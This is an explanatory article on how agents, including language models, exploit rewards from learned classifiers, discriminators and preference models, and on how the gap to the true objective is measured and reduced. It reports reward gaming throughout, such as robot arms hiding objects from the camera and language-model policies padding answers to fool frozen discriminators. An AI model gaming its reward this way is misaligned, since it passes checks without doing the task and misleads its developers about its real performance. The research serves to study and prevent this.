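# How agents exploit rewards from learned classifiers, and how the gap to the true objective is measured

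## How a classifier becomes a reward and why training finds its mistakes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the text of a question, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The agent then receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this scheme to language models by treating the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action.

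Most tasks, unlike video games, have no built-in score. No sensor measures whether a cloth hangs properly over a box or whether a summary is faithful to its source. Developers therefore often train a classifier, a model that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes, and use its output as the agent's reward. A classifier used this way is called a reward model. Its output is a proxy reward, a substitute for the oracle reward (also called the true reward), which would score the real goal correctly but is usually unavailable. An agent can exploit the classifier's mistakes to earn a high total proxy reward without completing the task.

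Specification gaming, which is behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, is older than learned rewards. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt could dump its dirt on the floor and pick it up again. The general principle behind such cases is Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to reward models. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to accompany real quality, but strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely represented, where the proxy reward no longer tracks quality.

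The result is usually called reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the proxy return while the true return falls or stalls. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, lists several mechanisms under this name: exploiting learned rewards, exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against pooling them into one rate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates reward gaming, in which the reward function rewards behaviour it should not, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed. Exploiting a classifier's mistakes is reward gaming, because the classifier runs as its developers built it and a better classifier would in principle remove the problem.

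### Three kinds of verdict

A success classifier takes a state, usually an image, and estimates the probability that the task is done. In the basic method, described in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a user supplies images labelled as success or failure, a neural network learns to predict the label, and the robot then practises with the logarithm of the predicted success probability as its reward. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the search some guidance before the first success. Robot researchers still use classifier rewards, sometimes in a simpler form. *PAKT* (2026), which teaches robots assembly tasks such as inserting a peg or a memory module, uses a separate classifier for each of four tasks and gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

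A discriminator estimates the probability D that a piece of behaviour came from an expert rather than the agent. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) took the idea from image generation. The discriminator learns to distinguish recordings of the expert from the agent's own behaviour, while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. A common reward is −ln(1 − D) (*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, 2021), which is about 0.7 at D = 0.5 and about 3 at D = 0.95, and grows without limit as D approaches 1.

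*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to train language models, with a second language model as the judge. The judge reads a question and a final answer, but not the reasoning, and outputs one of two tokens, "reference" or "generated". The reward is the probability of "reference", and badly formatted answers earn zero. The judge gets no labels showing which answers are correct. On integer multiplication and two other tasks with checkable answers, this method used the checker only for evaluation, yet it matched training on the checker when the judge was capable enough and training ran long enough. A learned reward can therefore capture much of the true objective, at least where answers leave little room for style.

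A preference model classifies pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network gives every step a reward, and the sum over clip A is its score R(A). The Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

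P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the human choices as closely as possible. The agent then receives the network's reward for each step directly, without any comparison.

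The formula depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B), so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore determine only relative rewards. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned reward to an average of zero and a constant spread. This rescaling does not harm training, but it makes it harder to measure how far the learned reward overstates an agent's performance.

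### Why a small error rate does not stay small

A classifier's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of examples. It applies during training only while the agent's behaviour resembles those examples. Training steadily reduces that resemblance, because each update makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, whether or not the score is correct.

If the starting policy occasionally produces a false positive, a failure that the classifier accepts, that failure earns the reward of a success, so the next version of the policy produces more like it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a class of mistakes can be too rare to dominate a judge's accuracy figures and still dominate the policy after optimisation. Exploration also takes the agent to states unlike anything in the classifier's training data, where the classifier has to extrapolate and may be badly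 wrong. Singh and colleagues give this as the reason why a naively trained success classifier is easy to exploit. The reward model has some protection because the agent cannot feed it arbitrary pixels. As Leike and colleagues observe, the agent has to bring about the deceptive observation through its own actions in its environment.

A policy's distance from its starting point is a poor guide to how much it exploits the proxy's errors. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the proxy overrates. Raising the overrated output's probability from 33% to 40% barely changes the policy but increases the undeserved reward it collects. Shifting most of the probability to a correctly scored output changes the policy much more, yet reduces that reward.

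Training also affects false positives and false negatives differently. A policy moves towards high scores, so it repeats the failures that the classifier accepts. When the classifier rejects a real success, training leads the policy away from it, and the error rarely recurs. For this reason, Singh and colleagues attribute exploitation to false positives. False negatives do less obvious harm, since an agent that earns no reward for succeeding may never learn to succeed.

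Exploitation needs three conditions together: the policy can reach the error, the error pays more than the alternatives, and nobody corrects it.

A language model gives nearly every possible text some positive probability, so how much a classifier's mistake matters depends on how likely training is to find it in practice. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact updates, that training on the proxy or the true reward gives nearly the same policy if the two differ only on outputs that are rare enough at the start. However, the paper's bound on "rare enough" shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee is much weaker for long runs.

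The effect of a scoring error depends on how the output's proxy reward compares with those of other outputs. In the clearest harmful case that Shang and colleagues identify, a bad output earns a higher proxy reward than the best output. A bad output that scores below the policy's current average is usually harmless, because training makes it less likely anyway. If an output scores above the average but below the best, the policy can still shift toward it when it starts out more likely than the best output, and training may then stall around it for an arbitrarily long time. For the same reason, wrongly giving a mediocre output a very low score can speed up learning, because the policy no longer gets stuck on it.

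These results suggest that the number of errors a reward model makes should be a poor predictor of how training turns out, and experiments in the same paper support this. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and tested whether a reward model's ranking accuracy (how often it puts the preferred answer first) predicted the gain in true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4, even for variants of the measure that ignore errors likely to be harmless, and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of the true reward, so its errors carry over into the comparison. Even so, the results give little support for choosing a reward model by its test accuracy.

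Correcting a reward model's mistakes requires new information about the agent's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested training without it by gathering all their comparisons at the start, and the network captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Leike and colleagues conclude more generally that if a reward model's parameters are frozen, its loopholes stay open after the agent finds them.

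A co-trained reward model, which keeps learning while the agent trains on it, can correct some of its mistakes. Bou and colleagues retrain their judge on the generator's latest answers. Once the generator matches the length and formatting of the reference answers, those features no longer help the judge, so it has to rely on less superficial ones. A judge that becomes too strong too quickly leaves the generator without a useful signal, so Bou and colleagues skip judge updates while its accuracy is above a set level. Co-training may still fail to remove the errors that matter. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy and its evaluator often come to share blind spots.

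### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers commonly try to limit exploitation by keeping the policy close to where it started. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from that of the starting policy, and the penalty charges a price b for each unit of it. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − b × KL(trained policy, starting policy)

For a single choice among possible behaviours this problem has an exact solution. Take each behaviour's starting probability p, multiply it by exp(r/b), where r is its reward, and divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one:

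new probability = p × exp(r/b) / Z, where Z is the sum of p × exp(r/b) over all behaviours

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that the reweighted policy, q, is the only policy that maximises the penalised objective. For any policy, the objective equals b × ln Z minus b times the KL divergence between that policy and q. The term b × ln Z is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The formula is older than its use on language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

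This invented example applies the formula to a good classifier. At the start, 10% of an agent's attempts succeed, and the classifier scores them 0.90. Another 1% are lookalike failures, such as a gripper hiding the object from the camera, and these score 0.95. The other 89% are plain failures, which score 0.05. If scores above 0.5 count as success, the classifier is right on 99% of attempts.

At b = 0.2, the optimal policy succeeds in about 80% of attempts, a large improvement over the starting policy. As b decreases, true success peaks at about 86% near b = 0.12, then falls to about 45% at b = 0.02 and about 6% at b = 0.01, which is lower than before training. The average score keeps rising, from 0.14 at the start to 0.82 at b = 0.2, 0.93 at b = 0.02 and 0.95 at b = 0.01. A developer who watched only the score would see continued progress and could not tell where true success peaked.

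A lookalike scores 0.05 more than a success but is ten times rarer at the start. Under the penalty, that rarity puts lookalikes at a disadvantage of b × ln 10, or about 2.3b. When b falls below about 0.022, the extra score exceeds this disadvantage, and lookalikes become more common than successes.

Small changes to the example show that the 99% figure does not determine how often the trained agent succeeds. Suppose the lookalikes score 0.89 instead of 0.95. The classifier makes the same mistakes at the threshold, yet at b = 0.01 the agent succeeds about 96% of the time, because lookalikes no longer score higher than real successes. Or suppose the lookalikes still score 0.95 but begin at one in a million attempts, with plain failures making up the difference. At b = 0.01 the success rate is then 99.9%, and b has to fall to about 0.004 before lookalikes are as common as successes. The rule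 in *PAKT*, with its cut at 0.85, would give successes and lookalikes the same reward of 1. Training would not change the ratio between them, and the success rate would level off at about 91%. This last result depends on the example's assumption that both are equally easy to repeat. In a real task, a trick that works more reliably than the genuine solution would still get more reward on average.

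The shape of the curve also depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. Wahi applies the same formula to five outputs and two faulty proxies. When the overrated outputs are rare at the start, true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 as the penalty weakens, then drops to 0.40 as it weakens further. When the proxy overrates the most common output, true reward declines from the beginning, so no stopping point improves on the start.

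The formula describes the end point of training but not how a run gets there. An actual run may stop early, stall, or never sample the lookalike, and the results of Shang and colleagues on rare outputs apply in those cases.

### Three measures of the damage

Researchers can measure exploitation using one of three quantities, and the differences between them affect how to interpret any experiment.

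The proxy gap is a policy's proxy return minus its true return, and it measures how much the reward model overrates that policy. Wahi uses this definition. Wang and colleagues use the same name for the true reward minus the proxy reward, so their values have the opposite sign.

The shortfall measures how much true return an agent loses by training on the proxy. It is the true return of an oracle-trained control minus the true return of the proxy-trained agent. The control is trained in the same way, except that its reward is the oracle reward.

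A classifier's rate of false positives and false negatives on the agent's own behaviour can be very different from its rate on the test set.

In the invented example, all three are easy to compute if a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The control trains under the same KL penalty, and the differences come from unrounded figures.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return | Proxy gap | True return of control | Shortfall | Classifier errors |
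|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 | 1% |
| b = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 10% |
| b = 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 55% |
| b = 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 94% |

The proxy gap makes sense here only because the score and the true reward both run from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning certain success. Most learned rewards have no such scale. If the reward is the logarithm of the success probability, every proxy return is negative, and so is the gap, even for an agent that produces only lookalikes. An ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of expert and agent samples gives a perfect imitator a probability of 0.5 because it can no longer tell the two apart. Simply subtracting the true reward would make it seem to underrate a flawless agent by half. A preference model has no fixed zero, so adding a constant to its scores can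 make the proxy gap arbitrarily large without changing the agent's behaviour. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the start of training, which removes a constant offset but leaves the choice of units open.

The shortfall avoids this difficulty because it scores both agents on the true reward, but it requires a second training run on an oracle reward. Error rates don't require a common scale either, but someone has to label the agent's behaviour correctly and choose a threshold.

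Even on a common scale, the measures can give conflicting results. In the table, the proxy gap halves between the start and b = 0.2, while the classifier's error rate rises tenfold and a shortfall of 0.15 appears. The proxy gap shrinks because the classifier underrates every success by 0.10, and successes are now common enough for this to cancel most of the credit it wrongly gives to lookalikes. If an agent never attempts the task and the classifier correctly scores it at zero, the proxy gap and error rate are both zero, but the shortfall equals everything the control achieves. If the task is too hard for both the agent and the control, and the classifier accepts every failure, the proxy gap and error rate are at their maximum, but the shortfall is zero because the control fails too.

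A shortfall can be negative. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained on a learned reward with agents trained on the real one. With 1,400 comparisons, which a program generated from the real reward, the agents with the learned reward did slightly better on average over five runs. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, making the task easier to learn by giving credit to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward.

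## Rewards learned from examples of success

As a robot practises, it soon produces images that its success classifier cannot judge reliably. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) recorded what simulated agents did when their reward came from a network trained on a fixed set of scored images. An arm meant to stack one cube on another blocked the camera's view of every object. Another arm dropped the object it was meant to lift but kept earning reward because its gripper was out of view. A two-legged walker stood still in a walking pose. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed set of failure examples prevents such exploitation only if it covers every kind of state the robot could reach, and no user can supply such a set in advance.

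### The agent's own states as failures

Fu and colleagues let the agent supply the failures instead. Their method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), needs only examples of success from the user. After the agent acts, the classifier trains to separate the user's examples from the states the agent has just visited. The policy then trains on rewards from the updated classifier, and the cycle repeats. Each time the agent exploits a failure that the classifier mistakes for a success, it adds another copy of that failure to the next round of classifier training, so repeated exploitation tends to correct the mistake.

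Fu and colleagues compared VICE with two alternatives. One was a classifier fixed before training, which used states from a random policy as examples of failure. The other was a true success signal, equal to 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The three simulated tasks were to steer a point through a maze, to walk a four-legged "ant" to a spot 3 metres away, and to push a cylinder to a target with a robot arm. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs. Ranges cover two versions of the objective, one based on success at every step and the other on success at least once.

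| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35–0.37 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71–3.93 | 0.62–0.64 | 1.01–1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended up roughly as far from its goal as it started. VICE did better than the fixed classifier on every task. On the ant and pusher tasks it also did better than training on the true success signal, so its shortfall relative to that signal was negative. The pusher result is fairly reliable because the runs differed little. On the ant task, the agents trained on the true signal varied so much that five runs are too few to show much.

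This is probably because the learned reward guides the agent before its first success, whereas the true signal does not. On the pusher task, Fu and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward based on the distances between arm, block and goal. VICE outperformed a sparse version of the true objective but only roughly matched this more informative one.

VICE needed millions of steps of practice and often thousands of success images, which is too much for a physical robot. Singh and colleagues reduced both requirements. They drew examples of failure from a buffer of past states, so that old experience remained useful, and had a person label some states during training. At fixed intervals, the program picked the state with the highest success score since the last label, and the person said whether it was a success. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than the more common choice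 of picking the state the classifier is least certain about, because their aim was to remove false positives, which have high scores, rather than to classify every state accurately.

A real robot arm learned three tasks this way, from 80 images of success per task. Learning to push a mug onto a coaster took 25 questions and about 90 minutes of practice. Draping a cloth over a box took 50 questions and about four hours, and putting a book into a gap on a shelf took 75 questions and about three hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

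| Task | Own states and questions | Questions only | Own states only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Agents trained with the fixed classifier never succeeded. Using only questions failed on the book task and using only the agent's own states failed on the mug task, but combining the two solved all three tasks. In simulation, agents trained on the true success signal failed to open a cabinet door in four of five runs, and the combination did better.

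In the combined method, a "no" from the person changes nothing, because the state already counts as a failure. A "yes" adds the state to the success examples, although it also stays in the buffer of failures. The questions therefore partly offset the method's own error of labeling the robot's real successes as failures.

### How success lowers the reward

That error grows as the agent improves, and a short calculation gives its size under ideal conditions. Let p(x) be how common a state x is among the success examples, and q(x) how common it is among the agent's states. If both sets carry equal weight in training, the best possible discriminator output is

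D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use this formula, which goes back to the original work on adversarial image generation in 2014. Suppose that every success example shows a goal state, that each of the agent's attempts contributes its final state, and that the agent's successes have the same variety as the examples. If the agent succeeds at rate s, a goal state is s times as common among its states as among the examples, so q(x) = s × p(x) and

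D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + s × p(x)) = 1 / (1 + s)

The classifier's output on goal states is 1 when the agent never succeeds, 0.8 when it succeeds a quarter of the time, 0.67 when it succeeds half the time, and 0.5 when it always succeeds. The output on failure states stays at 0 because none of the examples are failures.

With the common reward −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, the reward for a success is 4.6 when the agent succeeds 1% of the time but only 0.7 when it always succeeds. This does little harm in the ideal case, since successes still score above failures. But a real discriminator has limited data, and training continues to reduce its error. Once the agent rarely fails, its behavior differs from the examples only in incidental ways, such as lighting or an expert's habits, and the discriminator starts to reward those.

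The decline comes sooner if the agent's successes are less varied than the examples. Suppose the examples are spread evenly over ten kinds of goal state and the agent only ever reaches one of them. For that kind, the classifier's ideal output is 0.1 / (0.1 + s), where s is the agent's success rate, so it falls below 0.5 once s passes 10%. This pressure towards variety may be welcome in imitation, but when the agent only has to complete the task, it penalizes the agent for succeeding in the same way each time.

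### AGILE and its discard rule

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, built a remedy for this problem into a method called AGILE. Their agent moves coloured blocks around a grid of 5 by 5 cells, which it sees as an image, and follows instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model reads an instruction c and a state x and outputs the probability D(c, x) that the state fulfils the instruction. It trains to minimise

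average of −ln D(c, x) over the success examples + average of −ln(1 − D(c, x)) over the agent's states

The first term penalises low scores on a fixed set of instructions paired with correct final states. The second penalises high scores on recent states from the agent's own practice. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step where D exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It maximises the discounted sum of these rewards plus a small bonus for varied actions.

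The threshold makes the reward sensitive to mislabelled successes. As calculated above, a goal state's score falls towards 0.5 as the agent improves, so a small error in the estimate can switch the reward from 1 to 0. To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank each batch of the agent's states by D, discard the highest-scoring ones as probable successes, and use only the rest as examples of failure when training D. They call the share they keep the anticipated negative rate, and 25% worked best.

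Discarding the top-ranked 75% of states makes sense for a capable agent. If the ranking is correct, this removes every goal state as long as goal states make up no more than 75% of the total. Episodes last 30 steps and every step contributes a state, so an agent that always reaches the goal after eight steps spends about 73% of its time in goal states. With larger anticipated negative rates, agents learned faster at first but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. The rule also discards some of the examples that would have exposed the classifier's mistakes, because failures misclassified as successes rank as high as real successes.

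For 990 instructions about spatial relations, Bahdanau and colleagues could program the true reward, so they could compare AGILE with agents trained on it. The AGILE agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes and learned faster than an agent trained in the same way on the true reward. A third agent, trained on the true reward and also to predict from recent observations whether a reward was about to arrive, succeeded in 99.9%, which is 0.4 percentage points more than AGILE. As with VICE, the agent learned faster from the learned reward than from a sparse true reward, but this advantage disappeared once the control agent had help with the sparsity.

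Bahdanau and colleagues hypothesize that the agent learned faster because of the reward model's early mistakes. During the first 20 million steps, the model's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on the anticipated negative rate, while its false-negative rate stayed below 3%. Rewards were easy to earn at first and became harder as the model improved, which may have given the agent a sort of curriculum. Removing the early false positives and seeing whether the advantage disappears would test this directly.

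*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) argues that false positives slow learning. In its analysis, the speed of improvement depends on the average reward for acceptable behaviour minus the average reward for unacceptable behaviour, so any credit for failures reduces it. The analysis counts partly correct behaviour as unacceptable, although a curriculum would reward it. This is compatible with the view that false positives can act as a curriculum if their effect depends on where they occur. An agent that has not yet succeeded learns nothing from a sparse true reward, so credit for a state one step short of the goal can help it, while credit for a state far from the goal draws it away.

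The AGILE reward model needed more than 100,000 pairs of instructions and goal states for the agent to perform its best. With 8,000 pairs, the agent reached about 60%. But what the model learned carried over to new instructions. When Bahdanau and colleagues withheld 10% of the instructions from training, agents did as well on those as on the rest.

In a harder task, the agent had to arrange blocks in shapes such as a line or a circle, and the researchers deliberately wrote no true reward. They trained ten pairs of policy and reward model for each version of the task and chose the pair whose policy earned the most proxy reward. Human judges rated the arrangement correct in 58% of 200 episodes. The rate was 92% when only the four necessary blocks were present and 24% when there were four extra blocks. Choosing by proxy reward can favour the policy that best exploits its reward model, but without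 a programmed reward the only alternative was to judge every candidate by hand.

Bahdanau and colleagues also tested whether a trained reward model could still train an agent after the environment changed. After normal training, they made all red squares immovable. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52% because the agent's usual solutions no longer worked, although nearly all of these instructions could still be carried out another way. They then froze the reward model and used it to continue training the policy in the changed environment, which raised success to 69.3%.

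The frozen copy thus recovered 17 of the 46 lost percentage points, which shows that its outputs remained useful when the physics changed. The remaining 29-point loss could come from errors in the reward model or from the difficulty of learning the new solutions. Separating these causes would require a control that continues training on the true reward in the same altered world. The test was also mild for a frozen classifier, because the change affected how blocks move and not what a correct arrangement looks like.

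### Measuring the cost of mislabelled successes

AGILE's discard rule removes both successes and convincing failures, so its results do not show how much harm the mislabelling does by itself. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to measure that harm in Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL's training loss has the same two terms as AGILE's, but GAIL compares state-action pairs and rewards the agent with −ln(1 − D) instead of a thresholded output.

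That reward is always positive, so giving it at every step can encourage an agent to prolong an episode just to collect more. Żołna and colleagues avoided this by giving the reward once, at the end. Their discriminator takes the whole episode as input, along with the instruction, because an instruction such as "pick up a box in front of you" refers to where things were at the start.

The oracle filtering test uses the true reward only to remove the agent's successful episodes from the set of failures before each discriminator update. The agent never receives the true reward, and the discriminator's other mistakes remain, so any improvement over ordinary GAIL comes from removing mislabelled successes.

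Żołna and colleagues also proposed a remedy called fake conditioning, which doesn't need the true reward. It pairs each of the agent's episodes with a randomly chosen wrong instruction and trains a discriminator to treat the pair as a failure. For instance, an episode in which the agent correctly fetched a key is almost certainly a failure at fetching a ball. A second discriminator learns to tell finished expert episodes from unfinished ones, and the agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' outputs.

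The tests took place in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent with a limited field of view follows written instructions. The full demonstration sets contained 125,000 to 354,000 episodes, enough for direct imitation of the expert's actions to exceed 99% success. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Level | Demonstrations | GAIL | Oracle filtering | Fake conditioning |
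|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 1/64 of the set | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Go to an object | Full set | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Pick up an object by location | 1/64 of the set | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Pick up an object by location | Full set | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Put one object next to another | 1/64 of the set | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| Put one object next to another | Full set | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

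Mislabelled successes lowered performance by 38 to 47 percentage points when demonstrations were scarce, but by only 1 to 2.5 points with the full set. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a small set of demonstrations. It can then give low scores to everything the agent does, including its successes, without misclassifying any of the examples.

Oracle filtering did not solve the hardest level. Fake conditioning did better there, even without access to the true reward. Some of the loss on that level must therefore have another cause, which the experiment does not identify.

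The paper also shows the danger of training the discriminator without any of the agent's behaviour. In one variant, the discriminator saw only expert episodes, paired with their own instructions as successes and with wrong instructions as failures. This avoided the false negatives but brought back the false positives. On the hardest level with the full set of demonstrations, the agent succeeded in 53.1% of episodes, far below ordinary GAIL. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the agent exploited the discriminator, which had never seen what the agent does. Adding the second discriminator raised the rate to 99.6%.

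### Treating the agent's behaviour as unlabelled

Xu and Denil propose keeping all of the agent's states in the discriminator's training, but treating them as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures rather than as failures. Positive-unlabeled learning is an established technique for training a classifier from known positives and such a mixture. Treating the whole mixture as negative introduces a systematic error, which can be subtracted if the share of positives in the mixture is known.

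Call that share h. Suppose we compute the average loss from labelling every state in the mixture a failure. This figure is h times the loss on the successes plus (1 − h) times the loss on the real failures. The second part is the one we want. The first can be estimated from the expert's examples, since those are known successes. The discriminator therefore minimises

h × (loss from labelling expert states as successes) + (loss from labelling agent states as failures) − h × (loss from labelling expert states as failures)

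The last two terms together estimate the loss on real failures, which cannot be negative. But a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorising its data, so Xu and Denil use a version that stops the estimate from falling below a set limit.

Xu and Denil fix h, the assumed share of successes, in advance, although the true share changes during training. In the ideal calculation from earlier, if the agent's actual success rate s is greater than h, the best output on goal states is h/s, compared with 1/(1 + s) for ordinary GAIL. At h = 0.5 and s = 0.75, this gives 0.67 instead of 0.57. With h = 0.5 the output never drops below 0.5, but with h = 0.2 it drops below 0.5 once the agent succeeds more than 40% of the time. If h is greater than s, the subtraction is too large and the discriminator is penalized little for accepting failures. This agrees with their results on a task of lifting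 an object with a robot arm, where low values of h produced discriminators that rejected everything, high values produced ones that accepted everything, and 0.5 worked best. They found that value by trial and expected the best choice to vary between tasks.

The experiments used a simulated walker and a simulated robot arm, with 50 to 200 expert demonstrations and five runs per method. On the walker, all versions of GAIL came close to the expert. On the lifting task, GAIL without image augmentation (random colour changes and cropping that make memorising harder) failed from the start, while the positive-unlabeled version came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL with augmentation. On stacking cubes, the discriminator in augmented GAIL began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The positive-unlabeled version did much better but did not reach the expert's level.

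Xu and Denil tested the discriminators on demonstrations withheld from training. As the agent improved, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting its training demonstrations but accepted fewer of the withheld ones. It had memorised particular demonstrations instead of learning what success looks like. The positive-unlabeled discriminator accepted both sets throughout.

The same technique also reduced the false positives described at the start of this section. Xu and Denil kept the reward model trained on scored images and added a discriminator that estimates whether a state is similar enough to those images for the reward model to be reliable. The scored images serve as positives and the agent's states as the unlabelled mixture. If the discriminator's output is 0.5 or lower, the agent gets no reward. On the lifting task, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true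 reward. A discriminator that treated all the agent's states as unfamiliar withheld reward the agent had earned.

Positive-unlabeled learning remains in use. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies it to agents that learn from recorded data to reach specified goals.

### Discriminator rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied co-trained discriminators to language models, where the examples of success are texts written by people or by a stronger model. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its answers alone. The discriminator scores GPT-5-Chat's answer against the small model's, and the small model's reward is the score given to its own answer. The discriminator trains alongside the small model, whereas preference models usually stay frozen while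 the policy trains.

Chi and colleagues tested the value of co-training by also training the same student against a frozen discriminator, which they had trained on the student's early answers. After about 300 steps, the student began writing extremely long answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), unlike the teacher's. With a co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The researchers chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so the final quality scores are weak evidence about length exploitation. The contrast between the two training runs does not depend on that choice.

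Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, made the same comparison with a reward simple enough to inspect. Their discriminator takes only eight features of an answer as input, including length, topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy was a small language model already trained to imitate demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. After that training alone, a judge model preferred the policy's answers to the original model's in 79.0% of non-tied comparisons.

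With a frozen discriminator, the average length of the policy's answers rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. The discriminator eventually scored a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen answer in only 7.6% of pairs. The win rate dropped to 58.1%, so the policy was better before it was trained on the frozen reward. When the discriminator was refitted during training, length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate rose to 85.8%.

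Removing length from the eight features almost eliminated the difference, with win rates of 83.7% for the frozen discriminator and 84.6% for the refitted one. Refitting therefore mattered here because the frozen reward had one large loophole, length, which the policy could easily exploit until the designers closed it by hand. All these win rates come from a single judge model, and Wiliński and colleagues warn that its bias toward certain styles or lengths may account for part of the gains.

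A refitted discriminator can forget earlier failures if it trains only on the latest answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a policy against a critic that compares its answers with an expert's, and reports signs that the policy exploits this forgetting by cycling through patterns that each fool the critic for a while. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counters the forgetting by drawing a fixed share of the failures from a pool of older answers. The buffers of past states in AGILE and in the robot experiments of Singh and colleagues serve a similar purpose. Older answers also tend to contain fewer successes, so adding them should slow the decline in reward that the calculation above predicts.

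The formula that turns the discriminator's output D into a reward also matters. The unbounded reward −ln(1 − D) can become very large for poor behaviour if the discriminator becomes overconfident early. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes a fix that caps the reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better formulas. Damani and colleagues use D itself as the reward, which always lies between 0 and 1.

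Damani and colleagues also multiply the discriminator's output by the result of a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, so an answer earns nothing unless it passes. The discriminator only has to score how closely a passing answer resembles a demonstration, and it needs no training on answers that fail. Labeling the agent's correct answers as negatives is harmless in principle in this design, because if they become indistinguishable from the demonstrations, the discriminator gives them all 0.5 and the verifier still separates them from wrong answers.

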